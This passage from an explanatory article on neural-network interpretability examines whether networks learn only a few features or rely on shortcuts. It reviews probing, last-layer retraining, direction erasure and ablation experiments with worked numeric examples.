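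A few features appeared in thousands of images, while most were much rarer. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared more features also tended to make more of the same mistakes.

Another result contradicts the multi-view theory, in which the images with the most features are the easiest to classify. The images that most networks classified correctly had fewer features than the others. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these images contain common features that nearly every network learns. The definition of a feature may also contribute to this result. A cat that looks a little like a dog could have high values along the components for both animals, so this method would count it as having more features than a typical cat.

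During training, the networks first learned many common features and then lost many of them, ending with few. This is some of the more direct support for the claim that networks learn few features. But principal components are poorly suited to counting features. A layer can't have more components than units, so they can't reveal superposition. The researchers also kept the same number of components from each network.

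Jiang and colleagues turned their observations into a simple mathematical model, which helps to explain why accuracy reveals little about the number of features. In one of their settings, there are two classes, each with 20 common features and 180 rare ones. Of the images, 70% contain five common features each and the rest contain ten rare ones. A network learns 20 features in total, seven common and three rare for each class. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. The expected accuracy is

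0.7 × [1 − ½ · C(13, 5)/C(20, 5)] + 0.3 × [1 − ½ · C(177, 10)/C(180, 10)] ≈ 0.84,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This network has learned only 20 of the 400 features. Learning 40 would raise its accuracy only to 0.89, because most of the new features would either be redundant or appear in few images. The model assumes a fixed number of learned features, however, so it can't be used as evidence that real networks have such a limit.

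### Features that pretraining misses

Better evidence that networks fail to learn useful features comes from transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on one dataset and then use its activations for another task. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that once a network has encoded one feature, it often fails to learn others that would compete with it. The new task may need these missing features even if the original task did not.

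Four points in a plane illustrate how a network could lose a feature that a later task needs. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the other. No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the point with the least weight in the training data and gets the other three right. It needs only one coordinate to do this. Suppose the network keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. A later task may require it to separate (0, 1) from the two points on the horizontal axis. A linear classifier can do this with the second coordinate, but with only the first it must get one point wrong. The example assumes, however, that the network discards a coordinate it doesn't need, although keeping both would have served the original task equally well.

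The main experimental evidence comes from earlier work by Zhang and Bottou. They trained four ResNet50s on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their final activations into one list. For comparison, they trained a single wider ResNet50 with as many parameters as the four combined. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new linear classifier for each task, including iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and CIFAR-100.

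| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One wider ResNet50 | 93.9 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet50s joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

Joining the networks hardly improved on the wider network for ImageNet but added about nine points on iNaturalist. Making a single network larger didn't help with the new tasks. The extra parameters therefore don't explain the gain, and the wider network probably didn't fail for lack of capacity.

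Yang and colleagues then asked whether the gain would survive if the joined networks received no more training in total than a single one.

| Networks joined | Training steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

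Five briefly trained networks did 12.5 points better on iNaturalist than one network with a longer total training time. Some of this gain might come from the shorter training itself, since long training on ImageNet could remove features that ImageNet doesn't need. The comparison doesn't include a single network trained for 80,000 steps, which would have tested this. The earlier experiment doesn't have this problem.

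Yang and colleagues conclude that the four networks must have learned different subsets of features. That is plausible, but transfer accuracy measures what a linear classifier can extract, and joining networks gives the classifier many more numbers to combine. In the four-point example, suppose one network outputs ReLU(*x*) and another outputs ReLU(−*x*), where *x* is the first coordinate. Neither output alone separates the two classes, but their sum does, because it is 1 for both points on the horizontal axis and 0 for the other two. A linear classifier can therefore separate the classes once the networks are joined, even though both networks respond to the same coordinate. Some of the gain on iNaturalist may arise in a similar way. To find out how much, the researchers would have to name a property that helps with iNaturalist and test each network for it separately.

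The idea that encoded features block competing ones is also a hypothesis, and the transfer experiments don't test it directly. A more relevant experiment, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, used images that combined handwritten digits with small photographs. In the training data, an easy but misleading feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. After training, the researchers replaced the final layer with a new linear classifier trained on data where the easy feature was no longer informative. The network with the new classifier reached 81% accuracy, compared with 90% for a network trained on such data from the start. With pictures of clothing instead of photographs, the figures were 94% and 97%.

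The 81% and 94% results show that these networks had learned most of what they needed to classify the harder part of the image, even though an easier feature was almost always right. This is more striking than the gaps of nine and three points, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence of missing features. The gaps do suggest that the easy feature kept the networks from learning the others as well, or at least made the others harder to read.

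### Training a second network to disagree

Another way to look for unlearned features is to train a second network that is as accurate as the first but works differently. Its loss combines the usual error on the labelled training data with a penalty for agreeing with the first network on unlabelled data, where features that predict the same labels in training may predict different ones. If training succeeds, there must be more than one way to predict the training labels.

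Suppose the first network identifies tanks by brightness alone, and the unlabelled pictures include bright forests and dark tanks. A second network that responds to the tanks themselves can fit the training labels and label those pictures the opposite way from the first. This shows that the data contained a second predictive feature. But the first network could equally have been the weighted one, which also responds to tanks but gives the same labels as the brightness network. Training against its labels would produce the same second network, so the result can't show whether the first network had learned about tanks.

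The second network may use the same features as the first. For example, the max and min networks use the same two features and both fit the training data, but they disagree on every bright forest and every dark tank.

Researchers can also make networks differ without unlabelled data, by penalising similarity between their input gradients. An input gradient lists how much the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. This method can miss a feature that is present. In the linear model from the theory of training, one feature was four times as large as the other, and training gave them weights in the proportion 4 to 1. If the second model's gradient must be at right angles to the first one's, its weights must be in the proportion 1 to −4. On a training example with the values 4 and 1, its margin is then 4 − 4 = 0, so it can't classify anything, even though the weaker feature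 alone predicts every label correctly. The second model could find that feature with a softer penalty, or with unlabelled examples in which the two features conflict.

Success is therefore more informative than failure, and it reveals a property of the data. To learn whether the first network lacked the feature, a researcher would have to probe that network's activations.

### Can features be counted at all?

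A more basic objection to all of these counts is that the same information can be divided into features in many ways. Let *a* be the brightness of a picture and *b* the size of the tank in it, both measured on a suitable scale, and define two new features, *s* = *a* + *b* and *t* = *a* − *b*. Since *a* and *b* can be worked out from *s* and *t*, both pairs describe the activations equally well. But a network whose score is *a* uses one feature in the first description and two in the second, where its score is ½*s* + ½*t*.

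Brightness is a natural feature to people and *s* is not, but that is a fact about our vocabulary, and a network may divide its information differently. Counting independent directions avoids the problem in this example, because the score depends on a single direction in either description. However, one direction can combine several properties that people would count separately, so the number of directions does not show how many of those properties the network uses.

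Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how many features a model has. They distinguish the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read at once, the number a network can compute, and the size of a fitted dictionary. These numbers can differ enormously for the same layer, and researchers choose the dictionary's size themselves.

The objection rules out counts without a stated method, but researchers can still test a claim about a limited number of features if they first specify which features to test, a kind of probe and a required accuracy. For example, they might claim that a network represents at most 20 of 100 listed properties, counting a property as represented if a linear probe recovers at least 90% of its variation. Finding a twenty-first would refute the claim, and finding no more than 20 would confirm it, though only for linear probes.

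The same approach can test the idea that networks learn only one view of each class. It requires a list of the views, such as a car's wheels, windows and headlights, and a probe for each view in several independently trained networks. Researchers can also use the same method throughout to compare how many of the listed features a network represents under different losses, amounts of data or training times, even if the absolute numbers mean little.

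Board games make it unusually clear which features a network needs to learn. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied a language model trained on written records of chess moves. To predict legal moves, the model needs to track the pieces on the board. Linear probes recovered board properties with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while the best sparse dictionaries reached only 0.48 on the same properties, so counting features with the dictionaries alone would have produced a serious undercount. Probes can also overcount. On a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, they scored 0.89 for whether castling was still allowed, because this is partly predictable from the number of moves played.

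A chessboard has 64 squares, so this network represented many more than a few features. That refutes the claim that networks in general learn only a handful, but not the claim about redundant features, since the positions of different pieces can't replace one another in predicting legal moves. Testing the second claim would require a list of features that are each enough to give the right answer, as in the experiments with digits and photographs.

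## Whether the features inside a network are used

Finding many features inside a network doesn't refute the claim that it relies exclusively on a few, because its output may depend on only one of them. To test the claim using the network's internals, researchers have to change a feature in its activations and measure the effect on the score.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe predicts a feature by multiplying each activation in a layer by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights on one set of inputs and test the probe on another. If the probe is accurate on the second set, the layer represents the feature. But the probe's weights aren't part of the network, and the network's later layers may combine the same activations differently.

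Suppose a layer has two units. A bright picture adds (1, 0) to their activations, and a tank adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (0, 1.25) detects tanks perfectly. But the network computes its score with weights (1, −0.75), so a tank adds 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to the score.

| Picture | Activations | Tank probe | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bright forest | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
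| Dark tank | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Bright tank | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

The network represents tanks but does not use that representation. Looking for units with a weight of zero wouldn't reveal this, because both units respond to tanks and have nonzero weights in the score.

A probe can also detect features that random weights pass on from the pixels, so showing that a network learned a feature requires a comparison with an untrained network. Showing that the network uses the feature doesn't require this comparison, because later layers can also use features passed on by random weights.

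### Retraining only the last layer

A network that follows a misleading feature may still represent the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird in front of the wrong background. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
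2. Collect a small second set of pictures in which each combination of bird and background is equally common, so the background no longer predicts the label.
3. Freeze the network, discard its last layer and record the activations that fed into it.
4. Fit a new linear layer to these activations, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
5. Repeat step 4 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

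The new layer is in effect a probe for the correct label. The earlier layers don't change, so any improvement must come from information already in the activations.

The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature for which the network is least accurate. They tested image networks on Waterbirds and on photographs of faces (CelebA), and the language model BERT on two text datasets.

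| Dataset | Label | Misleading feature | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These networks represented more than was apparent from their answers. For Waterbirds, the original last layer also used the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94% without retraining. Its score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as with the weighted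 network.

One network was trained to classify the bird in each picture, and another to classify the background. If bird and background always match in training, both tasks have the same pictures and labels, so the two networks should behave alike. On mismatched pictures, the bird network's output matched the bird at least 38% of the time in each group, and the background network's output matched the background at least 36% of the time. Neither feature determined the output for every mismatched picture, which is good evidence against exclusive reliance on one feature.

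It is weaker evidence about what a network learns from such data, because these image networks had already been trained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer of three kinds of network.

| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

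For Waterbirds, most of the useful information came from ImageNet. A network trained on Waterbirds alone did barely better than guessing, though the dataset has fewer than 5,000 pictures, which may be too few. On CelebA, networks learned about hair from the dataset itself. But most of the women in CelebA aren't blond, so a network couldn't get the right answers from gender alone and had to learn about hair.

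The stacked images, with a zero or a one above a harder picture, are a better test of whether an easy feature prevents a network from learning a hard one, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on them from scratch. As a control, they trained other networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half. This control is stricter than probing an untrained network, because filters learned for the top digits may also suit other pictures.

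The control networks reached 92.5% when the bottom half was a seven or a nine, 92.1% when it was a coat or a dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. With top digits that always matched the label, networks trained on the full images reached 99% on the sevens and nines, but did about as well as the control on clothing and vehicles. So in two of the three cases there is no sign that the network learned anything specific to the bottom half. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, randomising the vehicles didn't noticeably change the scores either. Networks therefore seem to learn only a few features and rely on them exclusively, at least approximately, when they can get every label right from a much simpler feature.

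The result changed when the top digit was wrong in one training image out of a hundred. The retrained layer then did better than the control on all three kinds of image, so these networks had learned something specific to the harder half. For clothing, the control already scored 92.1%, so such learning could raise the score only slightly.

Retraining the last layer can also change how much a network relies on shape rather than texture. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network using stylised pictures. When shape and texture conflicted, the network then followed shape 34% of the time, up from 21%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. The old layers therefore contained some unused or underused information about shape, but a new last layer could not make the network follow shape as often as training the whole network did.

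### Four neurons out of 32

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used last-layer retraining to find where a small network stores two features. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained the network to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matched the label 90% of the time. They then froze the network and fitted two new last layers, one for the digit and one for the colour, again with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

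Only four of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer received noticeable weight, three from the digit layer and one from the colour layer. Li and colleagues conclude that separate groups of neurons represent the two features.

The penalty itself could produce this pattern. Suppose two neurons carry the same colour signal, one with an activation of 2 and the other 1.9. To add 2 to the score, a layer needs a weight of 1 on the stronger neuron or about 1.05 on the weaker one. The smaller weight incurs a smaller penalty, so the weaker neuron gets a weight of zero even though it carries the same information. The readouts with the lowest penalty therefore needed only four neurons, but others may have carried either feature too.

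The experiment shows that one network can represent a shortcut and the correct feature at the same time. Li and colleagues report no accuracies for the two new layers, no repeat runs and no ablation of the four neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how common such a division is or whether the original output depended on it. Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about use. Networks trained on similar coloured digits reached 97% and 98% accuracy on new pictures, where colour alone would give about 90%, so they must have used the digit.

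### Random subsets of neurons

In larger networks, many neurons can carry the same information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons that feed the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50. A probe on 20% of the neurons had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of a probe on all of them. Different random subsets gave nearly the same result, so the information was not concentrated in a few neurons.

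A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature adds the same value, either +1 or −1, to each of 100 neurons, and each neuron also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. If we guess the feature's value from the sign of one neuron's activation, we are correct 63% of the time. If we use the average of any 20 neurons, we are correct 93% of the time, and with all 100 we are almost always correct.

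The amount of redundancy depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard up to 90% of the ResNet50's neurons for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of pet breeds and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. They could discard up to 50% for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and only 20% for a collection of flower species. Redundancy also fell when they retrained the network with a narrower layer.

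They fitted a new probe to each subset, so these figures describe how the layer stores information, not how the network uses it. But the figures show a problem with ablating neurons one at a time. If the last layer averages the 100 neurons in the simple model, removing one takes away only a hundredth of the signal, even if the network uses no other feature. Each neuron's effect would look negligible, as it would for covering one patch of fur.

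### Removing a direction

To remove a feature that many neurons share, researchers can erase its direction from the whole layer at once. If **u** is a direction of length 1 and **h** is the list of activations, the new activations are

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**.

The later layers then process **h**′ instead of **h**, and the researchers record how much the score changes. In the simple model with 100 neurons, the activations of all the neurons rise or fall together with the feature, so a single direction contains the whole signal.

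Erasing the direction given by a successful probe's weights can give the wrong answer about whether the network uses a feature. In the two-unit example, the tank probe reads only the second unit, so erasing the probe's direction sets that unit to zero. The table compares this with erasing (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which a tank changes the activations.

| Picture | Original score | Probe's direction erased | Tank's direction erased |
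|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright forest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark tank | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bright tank | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Erasing the probe's direction changes the score for both pictures of tanks, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network uses tanks. The scores change because the second unit was cancelling the tank's effect on the first, and the erasure removes that cancellation. Erasing the tank's direction leaves every score unchanged, which correctly indicates that the network doesn't use tanks. To estimate this direction, an experimenter can subtract the average activations for pictures without a tank from those for pictures with one, keeping brightness the same in both groups.

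### Erasing a feature until no probe finds it

Erasing one direction may not remove every trace of a feature, so an experimenter can fit a probe, erase its direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until the new probe does no better than guessing. The number of rounds roughly measures how redundantly the layer stores the feature.

This number is easy to misread. In the two-unit example, erasing the probe's direction leaves values of 0, 1, 0.6 and 1.6 in the first unit for the four pictures. A new probe that classifies values above 0.5 as "tank" is still right for three of them. Erasing the new probe's direction as well leaves nothing in the layer, so two rounds remove both the tank and the brightness. The score is now the same for every picture, and the experimenter might wrongly attribute this to the missing tank. Erasing the tank's own direction would have removed the tank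 in one round and left the brightness readable.

The number of erasure rounds also doesn't measure how many neurons are involved. In the simple model, a feature spread over 100 neurons disappears in one round because they all share one direction. Repeated erasure and random subsets therefore measure different kinds of redundancy. If the probes are linear, a later layer may still be able to recover the feature with a non-linear rule after the probes fail.

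For a useful version of the test, researchers can record the score and how readable the other features are after each round, then repeat the procedure, erasing the same number of random directions instead. If erasing the feature lowers the score much more than erasing random directions does, while the other features stay readable, the network was probably using the erased feature.

### When other components compensate

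Most research on ablation inside large networks concerns language models, which are usually transformers. A transformer's components are mainly attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and later components take their input from it. Removing one component may therefore change what later ones do.

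When a component is removed, two kinds of change elsewhere in the network can make it look less important than it is. First, a later head might subtract 0.3 times whatever an earlier head adds to the score. If the earlier head adds 1, removing it lowers the score by 0.7 instead of 1. Second, a backup head might add 0.8 only when the main head, which adds 1, is missing. Removing the main head then lowers the score by just 0.2, while removing both lowers it by 1, much as in the max network.

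With the subtracting head, 0.7 is the correct total effect of the earlier head, because nothing else supplies its signal. The small drop in the backup-head case is misleading evidence about whether the network uses the feature, because the same feature may still reach the output by another route.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent compensation is the subtracting kind and exists before anyone removes anything. The researchers gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in these core neurons in steps, measuring other units' contributions at each step.

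A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal drops below some level, and then contribute more. If a unit always opposes the core, its contribution should change linearly with the signal. Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In Gemma, one unit lowered the score for the correct answer by 2.1 when the core was intact, but raised it by 3.9 when the researchers disturbed the core strongly enough.

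This is good evidence for a standing opposition in that task. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question and chose units whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so their results don't rule out backups elsewhere.

Their analysis also shows why the ablation method matters. Researchers commonly replace a neuron's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to zero moves it four units below neutral, whereas the false statement moves it only one unit below. Zeroing therefore produces a "false" signal four times as strong as the natural one, rather than removing the signal. The average over many statements is usually closer to neutral, but it can still be far off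 for a pair whose activations are almost equal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a case that involves both kinds of compensation. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the language model Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying nearly stopped suppressing it. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, as expected from a standing opposition, but the backup heads hardly did. Whatever activates the backup heads must therefore reach them at least partly by an indirect route.

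A component that a network uses can also look unimportant when it is removed alone, because other components have overlapping functions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed attention heads that seemed to help two small language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In the model with 410 million parameters, removing them had a small but systematic effect on average across layers, and no effect on the layer that performed best. The paper suggests that several heads have overlapping functions.

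Ablating components together can have a much larger effect than ablating them one at a time. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped attention heads by how closely their weights matched, without choosing a behaviour in advance. Removing one group destroyed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy text that had appeared earlier in its input. The group contained all five heads already known to do this copying, along with others. Wang also erased two directions from the residual stream of six language models, the smallest of which has a 768-dimensional stream, and this destroyed 82% to 96% of the same ability. Erasing what many components share can therefore reveal that a model depends on it, even if the experimenter hasn't found every backup component.

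Researchers can also limit compensation by holding part of the network fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compared two ways of removing an attention head. The first let later heads change which words they attended to, while the second fixed their attention weights at the values from a run of the intact model. The results were similar, so changes in attention probably contributed little to the effects in that experiment. In models with stronger backups, a difference between the two methods would help locate the compensation.

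### A sequence of tests for exclusive use

The following steps would test a claim such as "this network classifies birds by the background alone." They examine the network's internal features and use raw scores throughout.

1. **Probe.** Fit probes for the bird and the background, both in the trained network and in an untrained one. If possible, add a control network trained only on backgrounds. If the bird is no easier to read in the trained network than in the controls, there is no evidence that the network learned it, but it may still use information that random weights pass on.
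2. **Single ablation.** Erase the bird's direction and compare the scores before and after, with matching, mismatched and plain backgrounds. If the scores change more than they do after erasing random directions of similar strength, the network probably uses the bird. Then restore the bird and erase the background.
3. **Joint ablation.** Erase both. A drop larger than the two single drops combined again shows that the features back each other up. If the experimenter removes heads or neurons instead of directions, this step should include any backups that became more active in step 2.
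4. **Check for side effects.** Fit new probes after each ablation. The erased feature should be unreadable and the other one as readable as before. If erasing the bird has also damaged the background, the change in score can't be attributed to the bird, and the experimenter has to find a better direction and repeat the earlier steps.

The claim holds up if erasing the bird never changes the score more than the random controls do, with or without the background, and if the bird is gone from every layer that the output depends on. A feature erased from one layer of a transformer can return if a later head copies it from another word. Changing the bird in the picture is therefore a useful final check, because it affects every route through the network at once.
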